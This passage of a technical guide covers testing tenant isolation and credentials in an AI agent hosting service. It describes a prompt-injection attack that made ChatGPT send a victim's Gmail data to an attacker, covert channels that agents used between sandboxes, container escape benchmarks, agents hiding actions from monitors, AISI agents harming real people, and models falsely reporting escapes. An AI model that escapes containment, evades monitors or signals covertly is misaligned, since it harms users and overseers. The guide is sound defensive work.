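- No process in A can read B's files.
- No process in A can receive a message from a process in B, even if both are trying to communicate.

The second claim is much stronger. A system that prevents all communication between A and B also prevents A from reading B's files, since B could leave a message in one of them. But A and B can communicate without having any files in common if they share a processor. A process in B can run heavy calculations for one second to signal a 1 or stay idle for one second to signal a 0, while a process in A times its own work to detect the difference.

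Other tasks on the host add noise, which slows this channel but doesn't close it. If B sends r signals per second and A misreads a fraction e of them at random, information theory puts the highest reliable rate at

C = r(1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With one signal per second and 10 per cent errors, C is about 0.53 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about eight minutes, and leaking a 100-megabyte repository would take about 48 years. A slow channel therefore threatens keys and passwords but hardly a whole codebase.

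Shared services can carry large amounts of data between workspaces. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reported a covert channel that the security company Check Point had found in ChatGPT. Code from different accounts ran in separate containers that could not connect to each other, but all the containers got software from one internal package service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that any container could attach text or binary data to an item in that service, and any other container could read it. Data too large for one entry could be split across several.

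Check Point used the channel to read a victim's e-mail. The victim's session first had to receive a planted instruction, for example from a shared conversation. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it. It also collected a command from the package service, fetched data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the data for the attacker's session. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point traces this flaw and the July 2026 compromise of Hugging Face to the same internal service.

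The attack did not need one container to open another's files, so a test of the first claim alone would have passed. The attack also shows why it is realistic to assume that two customers' agent tasks may cooperate, since one injected instruction can make B's agent help A even though B would never knowingly do so.

Even so, a service with shared hosts can't guarantee that tasks are unable to communicate. It can remove the caches, notes and folders it knows about, limit how much of the processor each task uses, and put sensitive tasks on separate hosts, although these may still share a mirror or a model provider. These steps don't prove that no channel remains. Most customers mainly need the first claim, which the service can test resource by resource. An evaluation whose agents must work independently also needs the second, as the July message exchange showed, so its operator should remove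 shared services where possible and publish the rates of any channels that remain.

### A paired test

For the example service, the tester uses the production launcher to start stand-ins for customers A and B in the test copy. Both must run on the same host, and on the same worker if the service uses workers. Otherwise the test could miss faults like those in n8n and Activepieces, which affected only tasks that shared a runner or worker.

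The stand-in in B puts a different canary in each place that A might reach: a workspace file, a temporary file, an environment variable, a small test server's reply, a build-cache entry and an uploaded result. It then keeps running. The test has four stages.

| Stage | Tasks | Action | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B together | A returns everything it can read | B's canaries |
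| 2 | A and B together | B returns everything it can read | A's canaries |
| 3 | A, then a new task for B | A tries to add a harmless marker to shared items | The marker in B's results |
| 4 | C, after the tester deletes B | C returns everything it can read on B's old machine | B's canaries |

The second stage reverses the roles because two workspaces can have different rights. B may have started later, when a folder already existed, or may have write access to a store that A can only read. If each of the 20 workspaces has its own canary, one run from each workspace covers all 20 × 19 = 380 combinations of reader and owner.

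As a control for the first two stages, the tester attaches one workspace's folder to the other and confirms that the checker reports the canary. For the fourth stage, the tester switches off the cleanup step. If C still returns none of B's canaries, the probe may be searching the wrong machine.

The tester should run the fourth stage twice, once after B's task finishes normally and once after stopping it abruptly, because a cleanup step may not run after a crash. The tester also needs to find out what the service reuses, which may be a process, a sandbox or only a disk. Removing a Docker sandbox deletes its virtual machine and everything inside it, but not a directly mounted workspace or the shared skills store, because both are on the host.

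Some failures appear in only one kind of run:

| Failure | When it appears | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reads the variables of B's process | Only while both run | The variables disappear when the process ends |
| A connects to B's test server | Only while both run | The server stops with B's task |
| A reads a temporary file that cleanup later deletes | Only while both run | C starts after the deletion |
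| A detects B's activity from the load on the processor | Only while both run | B has to be active |
| C opens B's leftover files because it received B's old account number | Only after reuse | A and B had different account numbers |
| C receives memory that B's task has released | Only after reuse | B was still using the memory in the earlier stages |

A shared folder that nobody cleans will fail the test in both kinds of run. Changes to shared items can be harder to catch because some take effect later than others. In Docker Sandboxes, an edit to an existing skill reaches running sandboxes immediately, but Docker notes that a new skill reaches them only when they next start. The third stage therefore needs a new task for B, and the tester should also restart any Docker sandbox that B keeps.

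n8n provides an example of leftover memory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27496* (2026) explains that users' code could ask for a block of memory that the program had not cleared. The block could contain data, secrets or tokens from earlier tasks in the same process. Deleting B's files would not have removed them.

Later data may overwrite part of a canary in memory, so the checker should search for fragments as well as the whole string. A canary of 64 hexadecimal characters contains 49 overlapping fragments of 16 characters, each with 2⁶⁴ possible values. Even in a trillion characters of random hexadecimal output, the chance of matching any of them by accident is about 3 in a million.

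n8n had already fixed a similar memory fault in version 1.114.3, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-61917 Detail*. The March 2026 advisory covered later versions of the same component, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27496* lists another set of fixes. A service that reuses processes or sandboxes should therefore repeat the fourth stage with every release. Destroying the sandbox after each task makes tasks slower to start but removes most of this work. The tester still has to confirm that nothing attached from the host holds B's canaries.

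## Adapter credentials: keeping the secret and limiting its use

The agent process in the example service never needs another customer's files, so the service can block all access to them. The adapter's token is a harder case. The agent process must not read it, but the agent's work depends on it because the code host accepts a finished fix only with a valid token. Even if the service hides the token perfectly, it still has to limit what the agent process can get the adapter to do with the token.

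### Possession and use

A process possesses a credential if it can read the secret. It can use the credential if it can trigger a request that carries the secret, even if another program adds the secret to the request.

Let U(k) be all the operations that the outside service allows anyone with credential k to perform. Let B(k, p) be the operations that the adapter will perform with k when agent process p asks. The adapter limits the agent process only if

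B(k, p) ⊊ U(k)

In the example service, U(k) includes pushing changes to every customer's repository. For customer A's task, B(k, p) should contain only fetching A's repository and pushing to one new branch of it. If p reads the token, anyone it passes the token to can do everything in U(k), even after the task ends. Letting p only send requests to the adapter limits it to B(k, p) and to the duration of the task. An adapter that forwards every request makes the two sets equal, so during the task p can do as much damage as someone who stole the token.

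Real systems often hide a credential but leave it widely usable. In Apache Magpie's set-up for Claude Code, GitHub's command-line program runs outside the sandbox, and neither the agent nor a sandboxed command can read its token. The agent can still run the program, and the network filter doesn't limit this because GitHub is an allowed destination. Magpie therefore relies on a person to confirm each command that changes something, and warns that a determined attacker can disguise a command so that no confirmation appears.

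Docker Sandboxes treat SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to remote machines and push code, in a similar way. According to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, the key stays on the host. Code in the sandbox can log in with it through a helper program on the host but cannot copy it, and a network rule limits which addresses the code can log in to. A two-week test described on DZone likewise found no API keys in a Docker sandbox's environment, although the agent made authenticated calls. Searching only for keys would not show a tester what those calls could do.

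### How a broker adds the secret

A credential broker adds the secret outside the sandbox, so an agent process can use the credential without holding it. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent's request carries a placeholder that the broker replaces with the real key. A placeholder also allows programs that require a key at startup to run.

Most programs encrypt their requests, and a broker can't add a secret to a request that it can't read. The broker in Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) can therefore intercept encrypted connections. Interception also lets a broker check the operation and the account, which an address filter can't do. But the broker then handles the secrets and the decrypted traffic, so a fault in it can expose both.

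Cloudflare also lets an operator set different rules for each sandbox. The example service needs this because each of its 20 tasks should be able to access a different repository on the code host.

### Four recurring failures

Many agents still hold their secrets directly. In July 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported on six months of attacking agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. The agents that it managed to exploit usually had the same four faults:

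- People could use an agent that held somebody else's credentials.
- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- The agent could read secrets in plain text.

Together, these faults let a colleague with no special rights ask the agent to run a command, read its owner's token and send it elsewhere. Where network controls were in place, the team had to work entirely through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. The team still obtained several secrets by leading the agent, in small steps, to print them in the chat.

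NVIDIA does not report how common each fault was, and most of the agents were connected to a chat service. The chat result is still relevant to the example service because the agent's finished work and messages to the customer could leak a token in the same way.

The first fault also involves misuse of the credential. NVIDIA recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the person using it. An adapter that pushes to B's repository on A's behalf would break that rule, even if it kept its token hidden.

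### Where credentials become readable

A token can end up in several places that no design document mentions. The table gives the probes for each.

| Place | How a credential gets there | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The launcher passes on its own variables | Return the variables of every visible process |
| Files | A command-line tool saves a login, or a developer leaves one in an image | Return every readable file, including Git history and shell history |
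| Memory of a neighbouring process | A helper inside the sandbox holds a token to do its job | Read the memory of every visible process, with all the rights the agent has |
| Cloud metadata service | The cloud provider offers the machine temporary credentials | Request them from inside the sandbox |
| Logs and error messages | A program records a failed request with its token | Make each tool fail and return the message |

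The usual advice is to put secrets in environment variables to keep them off the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable only when all the code in the container is the operator's own. An agent doesn't meet that condition, because the commands it runs share its environment. A launcher can start the agent process with an empty environment and add only the variables the task needs. This is safer than removing variables with suspicious names, since a token's variable may have an ordinary name.

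Some products need two tests of file access, one through the shell and one through the agent's own tool for reading files. Apache Magpie explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the file tool, which runs with the user's rights and needs a separate rule. A shell command could fail to find a password file that the file tool can open.

A sandbox's starting image can also contain secrets. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) cites an analysis that found secrets in 8.5 per cent of more than 300,000 container images. A tester should search the image as well as the running sandbox, because a file deleted in a later layer of the image can remain in an earlier one.

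*Security Advisory* (2026), from the hosted sandbox provider Daytona, describes a leak from a neighbouring process. Daytona passed a customer's API credential to a process inside the sandbox, which kept it in memory. The default image let any user act as administrator without a password, so anyone with a shell could read the credential and impersonate the account. Images without administrator rights could not be exploited this way. A stand-in that did not use those rights would have missed the leak.

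A cloud metadata service gives programs on a cloud machine information about that machine, often including temporary credentials. Its address is local to the machine, so a rule that blocks the internet may not cover it. Docker's *17,600 Actions* reports that the July attack on Hugging Face included access to a metadata service.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows run coding agents in GitHub Actions, the company's system for automated jobs. In an ordinary Actions job, every program runs in the same virtual machine and can read the tokens in its variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes in detail how the company keeps such secrets away from the agent.

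The agent runs in its own container, which GitHub assumes an attacker may control completely. The agent still needs the compilers and other tools on the host, so GitHub mounts the host's whole file system read-only, covers selected paths with empty folders, and confines the agent to that view. This hides only the covered paths. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a mode that mounts fewer system folders but gives the agent read and write access to the host's home folder. Command-line tools often save logins there, so the home folder is the first place to plant a canary credential.

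A model proxy in a separate container holds the token for the model provider and forwards the agent's requests. GitHub warns that this proxy doesn't distinguish between callers inside the agent container. A test script from a malicious repository could therefore send its own requests to the model at the owner's expense. The script couldn't steal the token, but the service would need a spending limit to restrict the token's use.

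The **tool gateway**, another trusted container, holds the credentials for MCP tools and starts each tool server in its own container. The operator can permit some tools, such as one for reading issues, and block others, such as one for deleting a repository. Tool servers receive their secrets in environment variables, which is consistent with NVIDIA's condition as long as no agent command runs in those containers.

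The gateway is especially important to test because it uses the host's Docker socket to start the tool servers. An agent process that took over the gateway could probably control every container in the virtual machine, including the one with the model token. GitHub includes the gateway among the parts it has to trust.

The firewall sends all the agent's web traffic through a proxy with a list of allowed domains. The program that sets up the network rules drops its permission to change them before it starts the agent, so the agent can't inherit it.

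**Delayed writes.** The agent has only read access to GitHub. To open a pull request, which proposes a change for review, it saves the request in a buffer. After the agent exits, other programs check the buffered requests, remove secrets and unwanted links, and enforce limits such as three pull requests per run. A separate AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. A job with write permission carries out the requests only after these checks.

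The delay gives the service time to inspect the whole result, and no token with write access is present while the agent works. This delay would suit the example service, because a customer rarely needs a fix pushed before the task is complete. The filters offer weaker protection than separating permissions, since a secret in an unusual encoding may get past them.

Before running a workflow, GitHub also uses its compiler to check for secrets in expressions, missing network settings, forbidden write permissions and similar faults. These checks read the configuration without attempting a connection, and GitHub acknowledges that they don't constrain what happens at runtime. To test the firewall, a stand-in for the agent has to try to reach one allowed domain and one forbidden domain from inside the agent container, then try to connect without using the proxy.

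According to GitLab's documentation, if the sandbox for its Duo agents can't start, the job runs without it by default. The network policy is still in the configuration file but has no effect, so a check of that file would wrongly suggest that the policy is enforced. Operators can now choose to make such jobs fail instead, and GitLab recommends testing with an agent job that prints evidence of what it could reach.

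### The Docker Sandboxes flaw: approved destinations that nobody checked

On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed a serious flaw in its credential broker that affected versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, by Peyton Kennedy, shows that a third-party agent kit could get a developer's real API key sent to an attacker.

Dupuis's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* describes a kit as a container image that packages an agent's network rules, credentials and storage. The kit lists the destinations that should receive each key. When a developer approved a kit's request for a credential, Docker recorded the service and the approved domains.

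The broker never read that list of domains again. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that the broker checked only whether an approval existed for the named service, then sent the key wherever the current version of the kit specified.

Kennedy tested this with a dummy Anthropic key. He approved a kit whose only destination was Anthropic's address, then replaced it with a version that named his test server. When he created the next sandbox, Docker didn't ask for approval, and the broker delivered the key to his server in readable form. The approval stayed valid after he deleted the original sandbox.

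The broker on the host sent the key, so the failure did not involve the microVM. The agent process did not need to hold the key or leave the sandbox. The broker was a confused deputy, misusing its own access to the key on behalf of whoever supplied the kit.

An ordinary test could easily have passed, because the key went to the right place with the approved kit. The network filter might also have blocked a probe to an unapproved address before the broker had to decide anything. But a new version of the kit could also add its server to the network's list of allowed addresses, so the filter provided no independent protection against this change.

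Docker's log would not have helped either, because it recorded the connection as allowed and contained nothing about the key. A tester therefore needs to check what arrives at the destination instead of relying on the broker's log.

The Hacker News knew of no attacks that used the flaw. Thirteen built-in services share the faulty code, though Kennedy tested only one. He first rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, then lowered it to 8.2 because the malicious kit is a file that the developer has to fetch. Under a newer version of the scoring system, he rated it 6.9 and Docker rated it 5.6. Kennedy and Docker disagreed over whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That harm is the main concern for the example service.

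Version 0.55.0 compares each destination with the approved list. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, which relays a BleepingComputer report, Docker now handles API keys and OAuth logins separately and treats an approval without a destination as missing, which makes the broker fail closed.

Docker had already applied a similar rule to another kind of secret. Version 0.51.0, released on 3 November, stopped filling in custom secrets that had no destination (Docker, 2026). The fault remained in kits for another four weeks. A tester should therefore repeat the destination tests for every way a broker can attach a credential, because the code behind each may differ.

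PCQuest advises users to upgrade, replace any keys that may have leaked and review existing permissions. Pinning a kit to an exact version by its hash would also have stopped a supplier from silently replacing it, but the developer would then have to approve and install updates by hand.

### The interval before the user grants trust

Docker's broker relied too heavily on an old approval. Two flaws in Claude Code caused harm before the user had approved anything. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Rashidi confirmed both flaws in the US government's vulnerability database:

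- CVE-2025-59536 allowed code from an untrusted project to run before the user accepted the trust question. It affected versions before 1.0.111.
- CVE-2026-21852 allowed a malicious repository to send out data, including Anthropic API keys, while the project was loading. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

An isolation test that begins after the user has answered would miss both. A stand-in that the launcher starts in place of the agent's command would also miss them, because the project has already loaded by then. The four moments described earlier therefore need a fifth, which runs from the first time a trusted program opens the repository until the protection takes effect.

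The tester can cover this interval with a repository whose settings and scripts contain harmless actions, such as writing a marker file or contacting a recording server. The tester gives the product a canary token, opens the repository and leaves the trust question unanswered for several minutes. No marker should appear, and the token should not reach the server. The tester then declines to trust the repository and checks again. As a control, the tester grants trust in a fresh copy and confirms that the expected actions run.

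The example service has a similar interval while the harness prepares a workspace, although it doesn't ask anyone a trust question. GitLab's Duo agents illustrate the risk. According to the Japanese edition of GitLab's guide to testing sandbox rules, a project's set-up script runs before the sandbox applies and can read every variable in the job, including the login tokens of the person who started it. Anyone who can edit the script can therefore influence what runs with another user's credentials. GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to it.

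If the example service's harness installs a customer's dependencies before starting the sandbox, the dependencies' installation scripts could read the adapter's token in the same way. The tests should include a dependency that returns all the variables and files it can read during installation.

### Testing the broker

The tester uses the working test credential described earlier as a canary to check whether the agent process can obtain the secret. Testing how the credential can be used also requires two test repositories and a server that records requests.

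| Test | Action | Passing result | Control run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | The stand-in returns everything it can read | No canary token | Put the token in one variable |
| Wrong destination | The stand-in sends a request to the recording server | The server receives no token | Approve the server for the test token |
| Wrong operation | The stand-in asks the adapter to delete a branch | The branch remains | Repeat with that rule off |
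| Wrong task | A's task asks for B's repository | The adapter refuses | Repeat from B's task |
| Wrong account | The stand-in adds a second account's token to a permitted request | The adapter refuses it or replaces the token | Send the same request directly to the code host |
| Changed configuration | The tester approves a destination, changes it and starts a new task | The broker refuses or asks again | Approve the new destination |
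| Expired token | The checker sends a request after the token's expiry time | The code host refuses | Send it before that time |

For the wrong-destination test, the network filter must allow requests to the recording server. Otherwise, the filter may stop the request, and the test won't show how the broker handles it. The tester should also have an approved destination redirect the request to the recording server, because some programs forward a credential when they follow a redirect.

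The checker has to decode the login field before searching the received requests for the token, because one common method for web requests encodes the user name and password together. The tester should also have the test code host repeat the incoming request in an error message. If the adapter returns that message unchanged, the agent process gets the real token, even though the broker correctly sent it to that host.

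The adapter should identify a task by something the agent process can't choose, such as the private network connection on which the request arrives. A task number inside the request is not enough, because the process can choose it. Relying on that number is the same mistake as letting a query tool's caller name the customer whose rows it wants.

The wrong-account test checks for the weakness that let Claude Cowork upload files to an attacker's account. A broker could have the same weakness if it adds its own token without removing one already in the request, since the outside service may accept either.

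To cover configuration changes, the tester should vary the destination, the operation and the repository in separate runs, then restart the broker and repeat each request. Deleting the workspace and creating another with the same name would show whether an old approval survives, as it did in Docker's case.

To test expiry, the checker keeps a copy of a test token outside the sandbox. It should try the token both after the task ends and after the stated expiry time, since the service may be supposed to revoke it early. It should also keep a connection open past the expiry time, because a server might check the token only when the connection opens.

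### Short-lived, narrow tokens compared with brokering

Instead of using a broker, the service could give each agent process its own token, limited to one repository and set to expire soon after the task. NVIDIA recommends using such tokens when a task needs a credential and revoking them as soon as the task is complete.

A rough measure of what a stolen token exposes is the number of repositories it opens multiplied by the hours it remains valid. A token that covers 20 repositories for 90 days gives

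20 × 90 × 24 = 43,200 repository-hours

A token that covers one repository and lasts an hour scores 1 on this measure. The measure ignores how quickly a thief can act, which can matter more than the number of repositories or the token's lifetime.

Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University measured how quickly exposed keys are used, Help Net Security reports. They published 300 decoy container images containing working AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys. In the first round of 100 images, the median time to first use of an AWS key was 51 seconds, and every AWS key had been used within 15 minutes, so a one-hour lifetime would not have prevented any of those first uses.

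The keys for AI services had a different history. Bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication, then mostly left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last image was published, someone emptied one account in less than a day. Keys that expired after an hour would have prevented that.

Narrow permissions also helped. In the second round, nobody used the AI keys with restricted permissions to consume tokens. But the attackers were bots searching public registries, with many other keys to choose from. An attacker who had targeted one customer's repository would still want an access token that opened only that repository.

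Temporary credentials can also give broad access until they expire. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two flaws in the package installation code of an AWS software kit for agents. The security company BeyondTrust ran commands in the sandbox and read temporary credentials there without breaking Firecracker's isolation. The possible damage depended on the permissions the customer had given the sandbox, which could include access to other AWS services. BeyondTrust recommends giving the sandbox no AWS role if its code doesn't need one.

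A short credential lifetime also gives little protection if the agent process can get a replacement. NVIDIA found OAuth refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, inside agents' environments. Someone who steals a refresh token can keep renewing access after the first access token expires.

Brokers and narrow tokens protect against different failures, as the possible arrangements show.

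| Arrangement | What a hostile agent process gets | What leaks if the broker sends the token to the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived, broad token in the sandbox | Everything the token allows, until someone revokes it | No broker |
| Short-lived, narrow token in the sandbox | One repository, until expiry | No broker |
| Broker with a long-lived, broad token | Only the requests that the broker permits | Everything the token allows, until someone revokes it |
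| Broker with a short-lived, narrow token | Only the requests that the broker permits | One repository, until expiry |

Docker's flaw was a failure of the third arrangement. Docker Sandboxes share stored secrets among all sandboxes on a machine by default, so the redirected key was one that every sandbox used. According to Kennedy, a typical developer's GitHub token can also write to that developer's repositories. A token for a single task would have limited the loss, even with the same fault in the broker.

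The fourth arrangement is the best choice for the example service, though it takes the most work. The operator has to run a broker, request a new token for every task and renew it if the task takes longer than expected. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that withdraws a permission as soon as the part of the task that needed it ends. The adapter could similarly hold a read-only token while the agent works and get a token with push access only after the finished result has been checked.

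If a code host does not issue tokens for a single repository, the operator can create a separate account for each customer, with access only to that customer's code. Each token would give access to more code than the task needs, but a leak would affect one customer instead of 20.

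## Letting a capable model attack the boundary, and what zero successes prove

Every probe described so far is a script that takes the same steps each time, so the tester can run it after every change to the service, and a new failure usually points to the change that caused it. But a script can't try anything its author didn't think of, and in Nguyen's work AI agents found serious faults that the scripts had missed.

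Those agents were model-driven testers, which are AI agents that run where the agent process would run, with the same rights, and try to reach a canary. They look around, guess at a weakness, try to exploit it and use the result to choose their next attempt. They can combine two small faults that seem harmless when probed separately. However, their runs cost more than a script's. The runs also vary, so a clean one may mean only that the model searched badly.

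A service needs both model attacks and scripted tests. Models search for unknown paths across the boundary, and whenever a model succeeds, a person turns its path into a script that runs with every release.

### How SandboxEscapeBench tests escapes safely

Testing a model in a sandbox is risky if the model is good at escaping sandboxes. SandboxEscapeBench, mentioned earlier, therefore puts a second boundary around the one under test. The benchmark comes from *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model gets a shell inside a container and is told to escape, with no hint about the weakness. The container runs in a virtual machine with no known flaws, and a file outside the container but inside that machine holds a secret string. A model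 that escapes the container can read the string but is still inside the virtual machine. Only an exact copy of the string counts as a success.

Each of the 18 tasks contains a documented kind of weakness. Four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the programs and settings that run a container, and six are in the kernel. For every task, Marchand and colleagues wrote a reference solution, a script that retrieves the string. This script proves that the task can be solved and that the scoring registers a success, much as a control run does for a probe.

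They also reviewed transcripts of successful runs to check that the model had used the intended weakness. During development, they found and closed four unintended routes, some of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine. An unintended route spoils a benchmark's score, but in a test of a real service it may be the most useful thing a model finds. The tester should therefore read the transcript of every success before repairing anything.

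The 2025 models succeeded mainly on misconfigurations. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, has since solved every task in the public set at least once.

Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses, so these results measure the models' abilities, not the safety of any particular service. An operator can use the benchmark to decide whether a model is good enough to work as a tester, but once the best models solve nearly all the tasks, it can no longer rank them.

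The design's second boundary contains an escape, but its containers could connect to the internet, a gap that a service should not copy. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened limits on internet access, added live monitoring, and reviewed how it designs the evaluations and their environments before resuming most of its evaluations. A model-driven test of the example service needs the same precautions. It should run in the test copy with invented customers, connect only to the tester's own recording servers, and have a person watching who can stop it.

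### A clean result from a poor tester

A boundary can look sound because the model refused to attack it or gave up early. In SandboxEscapeBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first response. It wrote something resembling a refusal at some point in about 46 per cent of its runs, and in 92 per cent of the runs it failed, it stopped before using up its budget. Its overall success rate was 27 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues could not identify the cause of the drop. A team that chose the newer model would have seen about half as many escapes from the same containers.

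Persistence doesn't make up for a lack of skill. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 never gave up early, but it succeeded in only 18 per cent of its runs, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49 per cent.

Some models make the opposite error and report escapes that never happened. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87 per cent of the failed runs that Marchand and colleagues examined, and in one run it submitted 94 wrong strings. These claims are harmless if a separate checker looks for the canary, but they would waste a lot of time if a person had to investigate each one.

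Stronger models also break the test equipment. In later runs with newer models, the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, and in 47 to 65 per cent of the failures of three other models. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits recalls that his main job during a test was to restart the machine by hand when the agent locked up the host's kernel. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape, because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. In an isolation test, a crashed run should instead count as inconclusive, because the search ended early. A crash that takes down the host is also a fault, because it stops the other 19 workspaces too.

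The model also needs a control run to check that it can find faults. In the test copy, a person plants a few known faults, like those used to check the scripted probes. The model then searches for them with the same prompt and budget as in the real test. If it doesn't find them, its clean runs on the real configuration are poor evidence that the boundary holds. Refusals and early stops should count as inconclusive. Many of the refusals in SandboxEscapeBench came with a question about whether the model had authorisation, so the prompt should truthfully identify who owns the system and who approved the test.

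Information about the target can also make a tester more effective. Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled when Marchand and colleagues told it which weakness a task contained, although GPT-5's hardly changed. An operator who withholds the service's source code from the tester is partly measuring how long an attacker would need to learn the system.

### OpenAI's containment tests of October 2026

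OpenAI gave its testers nearly every advantage. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the environments in which it trains and evaluates new ones. OpenAI had paused that work in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

The tests ran on isolated copies of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. Teams of agents worked in parallel and used hundreds of billions of tokens in total. They had the infrastructure's source code, its configuration, and documents describing possible weaknesses. OpenAI asked them to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes.

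The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents found unknown flaws in open-source components and misconfigurations in OpenAI's own services. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An operator who promptly installed every official release would still have had the flaw.

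The third objective drew the most publicity. Agents in separate microVMs exchanged planted secrets through shared hardware and services, without a network connection or a shared writable file. In most of these tests, OpenAI either pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a protocol for using it, and most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit. The results therefore confirm that such channels exist and that current agents can use them with help, but they are weaker evidence that an agent would find one unprompted. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has since added monitoring checks for agents that try to collaborate.

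Other trials began as if the inner layers had already failed. An agent started outside its sandbox, beyond the monitors' reach and in full control of its host, and tried to connect to the internet. Such a trial measures how much damage one unknown flaw would do, before anyone has found it.

The example service would do badly in that trial because its database, mirrors and adapter run on the same host as the 20 workspaces. An agent process that controlled the host could read all four protected resources. Moving the database, mirrors and adapter to other machines would put another boundary between them and an escaped process, though it would not prevent the escape. The trial should be repeated after the move, because the host may still hold a database password or have a trusted connection to a mirror.

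According to the statement in The Tribune, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their actions from its monitors. This claim is narrower than saying that no route exists, and it depends on monitors that can themselves have flaws. The Indian Express reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

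OpenAI includes the results in its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI uses these cases to decide whether training and evaluation go ahead. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed the flaws and cut off internet access. A smaller service can use its tests in the same way if it decides in advance which results would stop a release. Otherwise, the people who want to launch will decide how serious a finding is after they have seen it.

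### The most that zero successes can show

If a good tester makes many attempts and never reaches a canary, simple arithmetic gives a limit on how often it might still succeed. Let p be the probability that one run succeeds. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

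(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Runs with no success | Upper bound on p | Rough value, 3/n | Expected successes in 1,000 runs at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 451 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 95 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 1 |

If the model's true success rate were 1 per cent or more, 300 runs would produce no successes less than 5 per cent of the time. Zero successes in 300 runs is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 per cent, or about ten expected successes in 1,000 runs. The true rate may be much lower, or zero.

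SandboxEscapeBench shows how little a few runs without a success prove. In the original experiments, no model succeeded on any task in the two hardest groups. But each model had only five runs per task, so the upper bound on its success rate for any one of those tasks is still 45 per cent.

A tester can use the same equation to decide how many runs to plan. If a model finds a planted fault in one run out of five, the chance that it misses a similar fault 14 times in a row is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 per cent. Fewer runs would leave a higher chance of missing a fault that the model can find.

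Showing that a model succeeds at most once in a million attempts takes about three million runs with no successes. Many of the original runs in SandboxEscapeBench cost around $1 each. At that price, the test would cost about $3 million for a single model attacking a single version of the service.

### Where the bound stops applying

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs of the same model with the same prompt often start with the same ideas. If 300 runs consist of 30 groups of ten, and the runs in each group always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent results. The bound is then 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Varying the prompts, starting points and models makes the runs less alike. Agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, need a separate test, because a hundred clean runs by single agents put no limit on what a team of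 a hundred could do.

The value of p is also specific to one model. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview less than five months later. In that time, the hardest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench went from no successes to at least one each, although the containers had the same planted weaknesses throughout. A bound measured on last year's model can't be applied to this year's, so the tests have to run again when a stronger model becomes available, even if the service hasn't changed.

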